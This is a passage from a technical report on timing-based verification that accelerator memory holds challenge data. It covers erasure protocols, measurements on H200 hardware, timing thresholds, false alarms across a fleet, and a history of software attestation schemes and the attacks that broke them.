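then the prover cannot rebuild a missing label at the end of such a path in time. Extra processors do not shorten the path, because each hash on it needs the result of the one before.

A graph with arrows between all its nodes is impractical for a large memory, since a billion nodes would need about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arrows. Bursuc and colleagues built a sparser graph recursively, by joining two copies of a smaller graph through a connector, a network with so many separate routes that removing a few nodes cannot cut one copy off from the other. To fill a memory with 2<sup>*n*</sup> labels, the prover has to compute a number of labels proportional to 2<sup>*n*</sup>*n*<sup>2</sup>. It can do so almost entirely inside the memory it is erasing, by overwriting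 old labels with new ones. The prover cannot erase any working space the procedure needs, so that space has to be small.

### A helper outside the device

Bursuc and colleagues also replace the assumption that the prover is isolated with a weaker one. The prover may have an outside helper with unlimited memory and computing power, which sees every earlier question and may rewrite the prover's memory before each new one. The helper cannot take part between a question and its answer, because it is too far away to reply before the deadline. This is the idea of distance bounding, in which a verifier uses the round-trip time of a message to limit how far away the other party can be.

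Under these conditions they prove a limit on the chance of cheating. Suppose the full memory holds *m* labels of *w* bits each, and the prover uses only *M* bits to answer. After *r* rounds its chance of passing is at most about

(*M*/(*w* × *m*))<sup>*r*</sup>

plus a tiny term for lucky guesses. For example, the verifier needs 112 rounds to make sure that 6 kilobytes of malware in a 100-kilobyte device survive with a probability of no more than one in a thousand.

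This limit assumes that the prover never guesses the input to a hash. If the prover may guess, the proof replaces *w* by *w* − log *m* − log *q*, with logarithms to base 2. The loss is small for a small device but not for an accelerator. With 4.4 billion labels of 256 bits and a *q* of about 41,000, the proof sets no limit on a prover that keeps up to 18 per cent of the memory for itself. No one has described an attack that achieves this, and Bursuc and colleagues list the gap as future work. But 18 per cent of an accelerator's memory is more than 10 gigabytes, so a verifier who relies on the proof must also assume that the prover never guesses hash inputs.

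*Notes on software based compute usage verification* considers a more ambitious goal, in which the verifier would detect any undeclared computation by the prover during the test, but describes this definition as a bit too restrictive. Bursuc and colleagues limit only how much memory the prover has left over.

### Erasure protocols compared on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, using a laptop about a metre away as the verifier over Bluetooth. They erased 2 kilobytes on two chips and up to 8 kilobytes on the third. The protocols included three by Bursuc and colleagues and one by Karame and Li (2015), who set out to make Perito and Tsudik's protocol more efficient. The times below are totals in seconds with the fastest hash function for each chip.

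| Protocol | Source of the data | Share of memory erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | streamed | all | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | streamed | all | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | graph | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | graph | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | streamed | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
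| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | graph | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, light graph | graph | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best on every device. Streaming was fastest on the F5529 and FR5994, which have slow processors and used a simple Bluetooth module. The CC2652 has a faster processor with a built-in hash circuit, but each message passed through a more elaborate Bluetooth system, so generating the data on the chip was quicker. The protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs did well even though its computation grows quadratically with memory size, because the memories were tiny.

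The 90 per cent in the table comes from the choice of 71 timed rounds and a one-in-a-thousand chance that cheating succeeds. Gil-Pons and colleagues considered the hundreds of rounds needed for 99 per cent too slow over Bluetooth, but they would be fast enough in a data centre, where a round takes a millisecond or less. Their experiments measured speed on honest devices, and they took the security ratings from earlier literature. The measured speeds are a poor guide to accelerators, which have millions of times more memory, but the trade-off between link speed and hashing speed is the same.

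### Amodo's tests on H200 hardware

In 2026 Amodo tried the graphs of Bursuc and colleagues on a server with NVIDIA H200 NVL accelerators and a 32-core AMD EPYC processor. It aimed to wipe the memory in minutes without having to trust the prover's machine.

One difficulty is that ordinary programs do not control where their data goes. The operating system gives them virtual addresses and may move some of their data from the memory under test to disk. Amodo first worked on this problem with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Amodo built the wiping program into the kernel of a minimal Linux system and overwrote more than 1,900 of the Pi's roughly 2,000 megabytes of RAM, as well as an attached solid-state drive. Mistakes about which memory was safe to overwrite crashed the machine. For servers, Amodo thinks less than one gibibyte in total should remain unwiped.

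The server tests used a different hash function for each processor. BLAKE3 ran well on the GPU, while Dual-AES-PRF was faster on the CPU, which has special instructions for AES encryption. The difference makes it harder for the prover to use the GPU to recompute labels that should be in CPU memory, or the reverse. Amodo notes that Dual-AES-PRF is not a cryptographic hash. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues treats the hash as a random function, so it applies here only if nobody can find a shortcut in Dual-AES-PRF.

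Only labels that are hard enough to rebuild, called robust labels, may count towards the fill. The prover needs about 4.4 billion of them to fill 130 gibibytes, at 32 bytes per label. A single graph large enough to supply that many has 9.1 trillion labels in total, nearly 2,084 times as many. At 40.9 million hashes per second, the prover would take about 61 hours to compute the whole graph.

Such a large graph is far stronger than necessary. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which gives

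*q* = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

The smallest power of two above this is 65,536, so Amodo set γ to that value for the CPU's memory. It used 32,768 for the GPU's. It then divided the memory into chunks and gave each its own small graph. The theory allows this, since Bursuc and colleagues prove that separate depth-robust graphs with the same γ are also depth-robust when taken together. With γ at 65,536, a chunk of robust labels takes up only 2 mebibytes.

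According to Amodo, the number of extra labels per robust label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. Cutting each graph from about 2<sup>32</sup> robust labels to 2<sup>16</sup> therefore reduces the work to about a quarter. Most of the remaining speed-up presumably came from processing many chunks at once. Amodo scaled its measurements up to the memory in one tray of a GB200 system, excluding disks, and got a total of 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

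The figures above come from Amodo's corrected version of these results. The original calculation left out part of the requirement to use only robust labels, so its wipe times were presumably too short.

The 43 minutes are an extrapolation from H200 hardware, and the one-millisecond deadline is an assumption. The safety margin is also fairly small. At the measured rate, the CPU would need 1.6 milliseconds to compute 65,536 hashes in a row, so a prover with a chip that runs the same chain 1.6 times as fast could meet the deadline. The verifier can widen the margin by doubling γ, which adds only about 13 per cent to the work. Amodo had not yet published timings for the challenge phase, in which a verifier would catch a cheating prover.

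### Disks, and streaming reconsidered

Disks take far longer to wipe than memory. Amodo wrote hashes to a one-terabyte solid-state drive rated at 4,000 megabytes per second. After about 12 gibibytes, the speed dropped to between 70 and 180 mebibytes per second, probably because the drive had used up its fast cache. Writing to the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Amodo estimates that wiping 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, though it may be possible to write to several drives in parallel.

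These results weaken the case for generating the data on the device. Amodo chose that method to avoid two to three hours of streaming, but if the disks take a day to write, they limit the speed of the wipe more than the network does. If the verifier leaves out the disks, there is much less to send. A 400-gigabit link can deliver 130 gibibytes in less than three seconds and about 128 terabytes in 43 minutes. Streaming would therefore be faster than generation for any group of machines that shares one such link and has less total memory than that, if the verifier can supply random data at full speed. Cankaya is more cautious and expects either method to take tens of minutes for the HBM and host memory of a whole pod, a group of up to a few hundred accelerators.

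Cankaya also mentions a project, "Computational accounting", in which an auditor on the network streams data into all the DRAM, HBM and caches, then asks for the data at random positions under a deadline. It would be the closest counterpart to Amodo's work with streamed data. Cankaya said in June 2026 that it would be published soon, but it appears not to have been published as of early October.

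### The recomputation deadline and the locality deadline

Amodo describes its timeout as too short for the prover to recompute the data or retrieve it from another device. A timeout of one millisecond prevents recomputation but leaves plenty of time for retrieval. By Amodo's own figures, a memory read takes about 100 nanoseconds and a fast data-centre switch adds a delay of microseconds. An RDMA round trip takes one to two microseconds, so a prover could fetch data from a neighbouring server 500 to 1,000 times in a row within the millisecond. Even a machine 100 kilometres away could just about answer in time over optical fibre.

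The verifier therefore has two deadlines to meet. To rule out recomputation, the time allowed *D* has to satisfy

*D* < γ/*h*

where *h* is the number of hashes the prover can compute in sequence per second. To establish locality, it has to satisfy

*D* < *t*<sub>remote</sub>

where *t*<sub>remote</sub> is the time the prover needs to answer with data from the nearest memory outside the device. In both cases *D* must still be long enough for an honest prover. The verifier can relax the first condition by choosing a larger γ. It has no such control over the second, because *t*<sub>remote</sub> depends on the equipment in the building.

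A long chain of reads enlarges the time difference much more for a prover that recomputes missing labels than for one that fetches them from another device. Suppose the verifier asks an H100 for a million dependent reads and sets a deadline of 0.5 seconds. An honest device takes about 0.35 seconds, which leaves 0.15 seconds to spare. In that time, a cheating prover could rebuild only about 93 missing labels at Amodo's hashing rate and γ. It could instead fetch about 230,000 labels by RDMA and still meet the deadline, because each one-microsecond fetch replaces a local read of about 0.35 microseconds. A prover with access to a neighbour's memory therefore has no reason to recompute anything, and a stronger graph would not stop it from fetching labels.

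A deadline short enough to establish locality would allow a graph that takes less work to compute. If the verifier required an answer within one microsecond, the prover would have time for only 41 hashes, and a γ of 64 would be enough. By Amodo's rule of thumb, generating the data would then take about a seventh of the work. Bursuc and colleagues designed their light graph, with a γ of 16, for small devices that can do only a few hashes per round. On a server, it requires an even shorter deadline, because Amodo's CPU can compute 16 hashes in about 0.4 microseconds, hardly longer than one read from HBM.

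Without a probe that can enforce such short deadlines, the verifier needs another way to keep the prover from using memory elsewhere. Cankaya suggests disconnecting the machines from one another. Amodo plans to wipe them all at the same time, so that no neighbouring machine has free space for the missing data.

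## Timing noise, thresholds and false alarms

An accelerator that holds all the challenge data can still answer late, for example because it is hot or busy with other work. The verifier has to allow extra time for such delays, and a cheating prover can use that time to fetch missing data. How much extra time is needed depends partly on where the verifier measures the response time.

### Who holds the clock

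The verifier, or a device it trusts, has to start the clock before the challenge leaves and stop it after the answer arrives, so that any delay the prover adds counts against the prover.

A remote verifier can time a prover's answers without equipment in the data centre, but the measured time includes the network delay. In a separate test, which has the GPU solve computing puzzles continuously, Monfared and colleagues subtract a fixed offset for network latency. This corrects for a constant delay but not for one that varies. The prover can also inflate the offset. If it delays its replies by 10 milliseconds while the verifier is measuring the network, the verifier will later subtract 10 milliseconds too much from the time of every answer.

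A trusted box next to the server has a shorter and steadier path. Cankaya suggests adapting the network taps for this purpose, since they would already timestamp precisely. The box's link doesn't need to be fast. Cankaya notes that the SIM card's low jitter was what mattered when it timed a small device from inside it.

In Cankaya's system, the box would probably have to judge the answers on site. Messages to the verifier leave through a gateway run by the prover, which may release them in batches or at random times so that the verifier's devices cannot leak secrets through message timing. A clock outside the building would therefore also measure the gateway's delays. The box could send only a pass or fail result, because the last digits of an exact time could also carry secrets. Cankaya does not let the taps transmit timestamps for the same reason.

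The clock can also run in an enclave, a protected program on the server's own CPU. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) use an enclave to time a GPU over PCIe, whose latency they put at about 500 nanoseconds. The host's operating system can still delay messages between the enclave and the GPU, but this only makes the answer arrive later. This method fails if the host can change the clock that the enclave reads or if the prover breaks the enclave.

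Monfared and colleagues record both the total time and the kernel time for each residency test. The GPU measures kernel time while it runs the test program, which is called a kernel. If the GPU is untrusted, kernel time proves nothing by itself, because modified software can report any number. Even an accurate kernel time can mislead, because the prover could copy missing data into HBM before starting the kernel, and the GPU's timer would not include the copying. Kernel time can help an honest operator find out whether a delay arose in the GPU or in the network, but the test result has to be based on the total time.

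### Why honest accelerators answer late

GPUs lower their clock speed when they approach a power or temperature limit. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports average clock speeds from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz across 286,212 fully loaded H100s. In one test, the GPU logged thermal limits as the cause of 76 per cent of the clock changes.

*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that the rear GPUs in H200 servers ran hotter than the front ones and slowed down more often. *Lit Silicon* (2025) measured clock speeds that differed by about 6 per cent within a single server. Faulty parts can have a larger effect. *Green500* (2026) describes a cluster in which some H100 servers slowed down markedly after two or three consecutive benchmark runs. The vendor traced this to defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the chip. A verifier who saw only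 the answer times could have suspected cheating.

Chips of the same model also differ in speed. Golden and colleagues timed matrix multiplications on thousands of GPUs and found spreads of 1.6 to 14 per cent between chips, depending on the hardware and the calculation. When they ran the same multiplication a thousand times on one typical GPU, the time varied by 1 to 6.5 per cent. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 18,800 hours of data from five large clusters. The average variation within a cluster was 8 per cent, and the slowest GPUs took up to 1.5 times as long as the median one. Chips can also differ in how they respond to a change of load. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) found that four A100s of the same model took different times to change clock speed.

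Programs limited by memory speed vary much less. Sinha and colleagues found 22 per cent variation when training an image-recognition model, but only 1 per cent for PageRank, a graph calculation that spends most of its time reading memory. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) measured less than 0.05 per cent for a simple memory-reading program on A100s, with similar results on the A40, H100 and H200. They think the GPUs stayed well below their power limit, so their clocks did not have to slow down.

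This favours probes that spend almost all their time on memory, because a probe that also does a lot of hashing will vary more. But 0.05 per cent is probably too optimistic even for a pure memory read, because Ujeniya and colleagues report the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the slowest answers. They also averaged each result over at least ten minutes, whereas a bulk read of 60 gigabytes takes about 20 milliseconds, so an interruption too brief to noticeably affect their averages could double the read time.

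Legitimate work on the same GPU can cause a larger delay than any difference between chips. If a customer's model is using half of the HBM bandwidth, a bulk read takes twice as long. The probe may also have to wait for the GPU to finish work it has already started. The verifier could require the operator to pause all other work during a probe, which would make the times steadier but interrupt the service.

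Paging, in which software moves data out of a full memory, can make an honest operator fail the challenge. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters beside their challenge data, the two did not fit in the H100's memory, and part of the challenge data ended up in host memory. The late answers correctly showed that data was missing from the H100's memory, but the timing could not show whether an operator had moved it deliberately or had loaded too large a model.

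Traffic on the way to the GPU can also delay a challenge. If 640 megabytes are waiting ahead of it on a PCIe 5.0 link, it arrives 10 milliseconds late. Networks between servers are less predictable. Golden and colleagues timed AllReduce, an operation in which GPUs combine their results, across eight H200 servers. The times fluctuated by milliseconds, and the slowest were up to ten times the average. Within one server, large transfers took almost the same time on every run. AllReduce waits for the slowest of many participants, so a single challenge and answer should vary less, but the comparison still favours placing the clock close to the server.

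### Choosing a threshold

The verifier rejects any answer that takes longer than a threshold τ. Ideally,

*T*<sub>honest, slowest</sub> < τ < *T*<sub>missing, fastest</sub>

where the first time is the slowest answer from an honest device and the last is the fastest from a device with data missing. If an honest answer exceeds τ, the result is a false alarm. If a prover with missing data answers within τ, the result is a miss. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms and more misses.

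Monfared and colleagues saw a gap of more than 350 milliseconds on the H100 when all the data was elsewhere, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold. However, they leave formal thresholds to future work and give no error rates, and the 550 measurements they plot are too few to establish a very low rate. If *n* independent honest probes produce no false alarm, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is about 0.5 per cent for 550 probes. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the verifier needs about three million honest probes without a false alarm.

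In 100 runs, the GPU checksum designed by Ivanov and colleagues took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.9 milliseconds. They set the threshold 2.5σ above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single instruction to the checksum, as an attacker might, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold. Assuming that honest times follow a normal distribution, they estimate a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent. They repeat the test after an alarm.

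A residency test that runs all day needs a much lower rate. With the same σ and a normal distribution, a threshold 4.75σ above the average, or 4.3 milliseconds, would give one false alarm in a million. But computer delays often have a longer tail than a normal distribution, because rare events such as network congestion cause very late answers. If the verifier knows nothing about the distribution except its mean and standard deviation, the best general guarantee is

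*P*(*T* ≥ mean + *k*σ) ≤ 1/(1 + *k*<sup>2</sup>)

To guarantee one in a million this way, *k* must be 1,000, which puts the threshold 0.9 seconds above the average. A real system probably needs a threshold between 4.3 milliseconds and 0.9 seconds. The verifier can find it only by collecting enough honest measurements to include the rare slow ones.

### Repeated probes

Suppose an honest device answers each probe late with probability α, and the verifier raises an alarm only after *k* late answers in a row. If the delays are independent, a given series of *k* probes causes a false alarm with probability α<sup>*k*</sup>, so using two probes instead of one reduces a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand to one in a million. Misses become slightly more likely. If a cheating prover answers each probe on time with probability β, the verifier misses it with probability 1 − (1 − β)<sup>*k*</sup>,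 which is about 2 per cent for two probes and a β of 1 per cent.

An announced or predictable retest is much weaker. Repeating the test works for Ivanov and colleagues because their verifier checks whether the right code is running now, so a later pass is enough. In a residency test, a prover that fails because its data is in host memory can copy 60 gigabytes back to the accelerator in about a second and pass from then on. A successful retest therefore doesn't explain the first late answer. The verifier should record every late answer and look for more in later probes that the prover can't predict.

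The verifier can also average the times. If the delays are independent, the standard deviation of an average of *n* times is σ/√*n*, so averaging 100 probes reduces the noise to a tenth. This helps detect a prover that permanently keeps a small part of the data elsewhere. Averaging is poor at catching occasional cheating, because one answer that is 350 milliseconds late raises the average of 100 answers by only 3.5 milliseconds.

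Many delays are correlated. Sinha and colleagues found the same variation on different days and at different times of day, and Ujeniya and colleagues found that each chip had its own lasting pattern of speed, power use and temperature. If one GPU in a thousand has poor cooling and always responds late, requiring two late responses instead of one leaves the fleet's false-alarm rate at one in a thousand, because the same GPUs are late both times.

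Averaging runs into the same limit. If ρ is the correlation between the delays of any two probes, the variance of the average is

σ<sup>2</sup> × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With ρ at 0.5, the standard deviation never falls below 71 per cent of its original value, however many probes the verifier sends.

The verifier can remove much of this correlation by comparing each GPU with its own earlier times. But then the prover has an incentive to run its GPUs slowly during calibration to have time to spare later. To prevent this, the verifier should supervise the calibration and reject any GPU much slower than others of its model until the operator has repaired it.

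### False alarms across a fleet

Probing 100,000 GPUs once a minute produces 144 million probes a day. Even if only one honest answer in a million is late, the verifier gets 144 false alarms a day. It would get 720,000 a day at the 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate that Ivanov and colleagues accept for a single test.

If the delays are independent, the verifier can ignore most of these alarms and investigate only GPUs with repeated ones. At a rate of one in a million, two false alarms would occur on the same GPU within a day only about once every ten days across the whole fleet. A GPU whose data was missing all day would produce up to 1,440 alarms. If the delays are correlated, however, many of the GPUs with repeated alarms will have their data in place but have a bad fan or a loose heat sink.

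A prover could instead spread its cheating over many GPUs, so that each is late only once. To detect this, the verifier has to track the total number of late answers. Suppose it investigates only when the daily count reaches twice the expected number. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the prover could add almost 144 late answers a day without triggering an investigation. Each late answer represents, on average, about a minute in which one GPU's data was missing, so the prover would gain less than two and a half GPU-hours a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, it could hide the equivalent of 500 GPUs working around the clock. The acceptable rate therefore depends on how much hidden computation would matter under the treaty and how many alarms inspectors can investigate.

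A late answer doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or cheating, so investigating an alarm raises a political problem. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheating state can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the other side treated every malfunction as a violation. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks, ending with a decision on whether each problem was a technical fault or deliberate cheating. For a late GPU, the first check might be a review of its temperature record and the last a physical inspection.

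### How much data could be missing

Every threshold leaves some amount of data that the prover can keep elsewhere without detection. That amount is at most about

*M* ≈ *B*<sub>link</sub> × (ε + *T*<sub>overlap</sub>)

Here *B*<sub>link</sub> is the bandwidth of the link to the missing data, and the timing tolerance ε is the threshold minus the prover's fastest possible honest response time. *T*<sub>overlap</sub> is the part of the honest running time during which the prover can fetch missing data in the background.

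If no overlap is possible, a tolerance of 50 milliseconds allows enough time to transfer about 3 gigabytes at 63 gigabytes per second, the PCIe 5.0 rate after encoding overhead. Grace Hopper's faster link can transfer 22.5 gigabytes in the same time.

The timing variation between honest GPUs can be converted into an amount of missing data in the same way. If the verifier uses one threshold for all GPUs, it has to set that threshold high enough for the slowest honest one, and a prover with a fast GPU can use the difference to hide missing data. The table assumes a probe that takes the fastest GPU 100 milliseconds.

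| Variation the verifier allows for | Tolerance | Data that could be missing over PCIe 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, memory-reading program (Ujeniya and colleagues) | 0.05 ms | 3 MB |
| 1%, PageRank (Sinha and colleagues) | 1 ms | 63 MB |
| 14%, largest spread in matrix multiplication (Golden and colleagues) | 14 ms | 0.9 GB |
| Outlier taking 1.5 times as long (Sinha and colleagues) | 50 ms | 3.2 GB |
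| Clock at 1,200 instead of 1,980 MHz, if the probe slows in proportion | 65 ms | 4.1 GB |
| Other work using half the HBM bandwidth | 100 ms | 6.3 GB |

If its timing were as steady as in the first row, a probe limited by memory speed and run on an otherwise idle GPU would let the prover keep only a few megabytes elsewhere undetected. Allowing other work to continue raises that amount about 2,000-fold, to 6.3 gigabytes. That is still only about a tenth of a 60-gigabyte challenge, but the figures exclude overlap.

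Overlap between transfers and the probe can matter more than the timing tolerance. If the prover knows from the start which data the probe will need, it can transfer data for the whole running time, so a longer probe makes cheating easier. With a half-second probe and a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, it could fetch about 35 gigabytes in time, more than half of the challenge.

Unpredictable addresses reverse this effect. In a chain of *n* dependent reads, the prover cannot fetch missing data in advance. If a share *f* of the data is missing, it stays within the tolerance only as long as

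*f* < ε / (*n* × (*L*<sub>remote</sub> − *L*<sub>local</sub>))

With a million reads, a tolerance of 50 milliseconds and a remote latency of one microsecond, an H100 could be missing 7.7 per cent of 60 gigabytes, or 4.6 gigabytes. With ten million reads, it could be missing less than half a gigabyte. Longer chains stop helping once the tolerance has to grow with their length. If the slowest honest GPU is 5 per cent slower than the fastest, the prover can keep about 2.7 per cent of the data, or 1.6 gigabytes, elsewhere however long the chain is.

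The probe should also run as close as possible to the hardware's best speed, because ε starts from the prover's fastest achievable time, which may be well below that of the verifier's own code. Ivanov and colleagues therefore wrote their checksum in the GPU's native machine code, and it ran about 230 per cent faster than a version optimised by NVIDIA's standard tools. A program that only reads memory has less room for improvement, but if the verifier based its threshold on the slower of the two H100 reading patterns that Manjunath and Ramachandra M tested, a prover using the faster one could still fetch an extra 0.7 gigabytes.

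### When to send the challenges

Monfared and colleagues draw the wait before each challenge uniformly at random from zero to 120 seconds, with an average of 60, so that the prover can't prepare for it. They also considered exponentially distributed waits, which make a challenge equally likely at every moment regardless of when the last one came, but found "no practical advantage" in them.

There is a difference if the prover cheats immediately after each probe. Suppose it moves the challenge data out as soon as it has answered, uses the HBM for something else and has everything back in place ten seconds later. With uniform waits, the next probe falls within those ten seconds with probability

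10/120 = 8.3%

With exponential waits and the same 60-second average, the probability is

1 − e<sup>−10/60</sup> = 15.4%

Uniform waits are safer for this prover because the risk of being probed starts low and rises. Right after a probe, the chance of another in the next second is one in 120, and it rises to one in 60 after a minute without one. With exponential waits, it is about one in 60 from the start. Exponential waits are therefore more likely to catch cheating that starts right after a probe and lasts up to about 96 seconds.

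Monfared and colleagues prefer the uniform schedule partly because it avoids long gaps that a prover could exploit. With exponential waits averaging 60 seconds, 13.5 per cent of gaps last longer than two minutes, but the prover cannot tell in advance which ones. However much time has passed since the last probe, the average remaining wait is still 60 seconds.

The advantage is limited to a factor of about two. With exponential waits, the prover can use the memory for 60 seconds on average before a probe finds the data missing, however it divides up the time. With uniform waits and ten-second bursts, it gets about 115 seconds. If every probe of missing data produced a recognisably late answer, a prover that used every such opportunity over an hour would escape detection with a probability of about 0.5 per cent under the uniform schedule and 0.005 per cent under the exponential one. Monfared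 and colleagues are therefore largely right about a prover that cheats persistently. For one that needs only a few short bursts, the exponential schedule nearly doubles the risk of detection without more probes.

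## Timing-based attestation of software, and how it has failed

Computer scientists have used deadlines to test untrusted machines since at least 2003, mostly to check whether a machine is running the right program. The designs resemble a residency test in that the device holds no secret key and the evidence is a correct answer that arrives in time. Critics broke several of the designs, usually by finding a faster way to cheat than the designers had considered.

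### Timing code and timing data

A prover that cheats on a residency test loses time waiting for data from slower memory. A code integrity test checks whether anyone has changed a program. A prover that cheats on this test may have everything it needs in fast memory, but it loses time running the extra instructions that hide the change.

Passing a code test does not imply passing a residency test, or vice versa. A prover can rewrite all the software on its GPU and still pass a residency test honestly, because it doesn't matter which program reads the data. A GPU can also pass a code test while most of its memory holds something else. The checksum in SAGE, the GPU scheme whose timings were used as an example for thresholds, covers 524,288 bytes, or about 0.001% of the 40 gigabytes on the A100 it runs on.

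Most code tests follow the same steps:

1. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, the challenge, and starts its clock.
2. The device runs a checksum function, a short program that reads memory in an order derived from the challenge and combines the values into one result.
3. The memory it reads includes the checksum function's own instructions.
4. The verifier computes the same result independently and accepts the answer if it matches and arrives in time.

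If someone has altered the code, computing the checksum as specified gives the wrong result. A cheating program therefore keeps the original values and supplies them whenever the checksum reads an altered location. It can't predict which reads these will be, so it has to check every one, which adds a few instructions to a loop that runs millions of times.

Suppose these instructions increase the work by a share *o*, the device runs *s* times as fast as the verifier believes, and the verifier accepts answers that take up to a share *m* longer than an honest one. The cheat passes if

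(1 + *o*)/*s* ≤ 1 + *m*

A longer test makes the delay easier to see against network noise, but it changes neither *o* nor *s*. The designer has to make *o* large by writing a loop that is hard to alter without slowing it much, and has to know the hardware well enough to be sure of *s*.

### Genuinity

Kennell and Jamieson (2003), in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, proposed a test that would let a file server admit only real hardware running exactly the expected kernel, the core of the operating system. They worried most about simulators, because whoever controls a simulator can watch and change everything inside it.

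Their system, Genuinity, mixed side effects of the hardware into the checksum, including the state of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a processor's small cache of recent translations from virtual to physical addresses. The checksum read memory at pseudorandom addresses and repeatedly added information about TLB hits and misses to its result. A simulator has to compute in software every TLB update that a real processor makes automatically. Kennell and Jamieson also gave each physical page several virtual addresses, which made the test longer and harder to simulate.

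A 133-megahertz Pentium completed the test in 7.93 seconds. A general simulator on a much faster 2.4-gigahertz Pentium 4 took 18.53 seconds. An "ideal" simulator, written for this one test, took 10.72 seconds. Kennell and Jamieson used that time as the deadline, which allowed an answer to take up to 35 per cent longer than the real Pentium needed. They acknowledged that simulators and the computers that run them would keep improving, so the test would gradually stop working for slower machines.

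In *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) described an attack that ran on a genuine processor instead of a simulated one. The processor produced most of the side effects by itself, and the attack only had to hide a small change in the software. Kennell and Jamieson had declined to share their code, so Shankar, Chew and Tygar rebuilt the test from the published description on a 1.5-gigahertz Pentium 4. The unaltered version took 4.71 seconds and the altered one 6.38, which is 35 per cent longer and matches the limit to the nearest per cent. Unrounded, the attack exceeded the limit by about 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation of up to 0.6 per cent between runs.

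With a different compiler setting, the attack took 42 per cent longer than the honest version. By the formula above, a processor about 5 per cent faster than declared would have brought the attack back within the limit. Genuinity couldn't detect such a processor because its checksum deliberately left out direct timings, which vary from run to run. Shankar and colleagues note that manufacturers already sold otherwise identical processors at different clock speeds, so a cheat could declare a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 and use a 3-gigahertz one.

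The attack shows that Kennell and Jamieson were wrong to assume that a simulator was the fastest way to cheat. They had set the deadline by the speed of the best simulator they could build. The attack doesn't prove that the original Genuinity software was insecure, since the critics tested their own version on a different processor.

Genuinity also needed the checked memory to have no spare room. In the rebuilt version, the checksum code filled only about half of its four-kilobyte page, and the critics assumed that the rest was zeros. They pointed out that a cheat could find space elsewhere even if a designer filled that gap with random bits, because a recent Linux kernel compressed to a third of its size and contained whole pages that were almost all zeros.

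Adding more side effects would probably not have helped. When Shankar and colleagues tried to use the processor's performance counters, some gave different values on every run. The verifier can use only counters whose values it can predict exactly, and a cheat can predict those too. Newer Intel processors also no longer gave access to some of the TLB and cache information that Genuinity relied on. Kennell's dissertation, *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems*, also demonstrates a software-based procedure. It proposes basing trust in a computer on capability, timeliness and determinism because physical security was becoming less useful for establishing trust.

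### SWATT, Pioneer and their critics

SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005) relied on the time taken by the checksum itself. SWATT reads a device's whole memory in pseudorandom order, which Ivanov and colleagues point out takes prohibitively long when the memory is large. Part of the reason is that random reads often land on locations that have already been read, so a program needs about *n* × ln *n* reads to be fairly sure of reading each of *n* locations at least once. An H100 reading 60 gigabytes this way, one 128-byte block at a time, would need nearly an hour, compared with less than three minutes to read each block exactly once.

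Pioneer, built for the Pentium 4, avoids this by checking only a small verification function. Once verified, the function sets up a protected environment and starts the program the user wants to run. But checking less memory leaves more room for what the Pioneer team called memory copy attacks, in which the device runs one copy of the function while the checksum reads another. The checksum is then correct, but the code it covers isn't in control of the machine.

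To prevent this, the checksum has to include the address of the instruction being executed as well as the address of the data being read. Ivanov and colleagues note in their 2022 preprint that a program can load its current address into the checksum, but that a cheat can replace this step with a constant without taking any longer. This could break the assumption that the code the checksum reads is the code that runs.

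*On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices*, by Castelluccia and colleagues (2009), described two general attacks on attestation schemes for small devices. One compressed the legitimate program to make room for malicious code. The other moved the malicious code into memory that the checksum didn't read and restored it after the test. Perrig and van Doorn, who helped design SWATT and Pioneer, published a refutation. Whether or not the attacks work against particular schemes, each exploits an assumption that a designer can check. The first assumption is that the memory contents don't compress, and the second is that the test covers every place where malicious code could be stored.

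### Timing across a network, and formal conditions

Kovah and colleagues (2012) adapted the checksum to Windows computers on a company network, so that a remote verifier could check a running machine. Their system, Checkmate, measures the network round-trip time using a special network driver on the tested computer. Doku and Dinda (2025) report in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* that Checkmate detects changed code with minimal overhead, but they list it among systems that still depend on complex software, public-key infrastructure or centrally collected baseline times.

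The length of the test makes this possible. If cheating adds a share *o* to the running time and network times vary by *J*, the checksum has to run for longer than

*T* > *J*/*o*

before the added time exceeds the variation. With an overhead of 1 per cent and a variation of five milliseconds, half a second is enough. A company controls its own network and knows its own computers, which makes *J* measurable. A prover that owns the building may be able to influence the network, and it may also pass the challenge to a faster machine.

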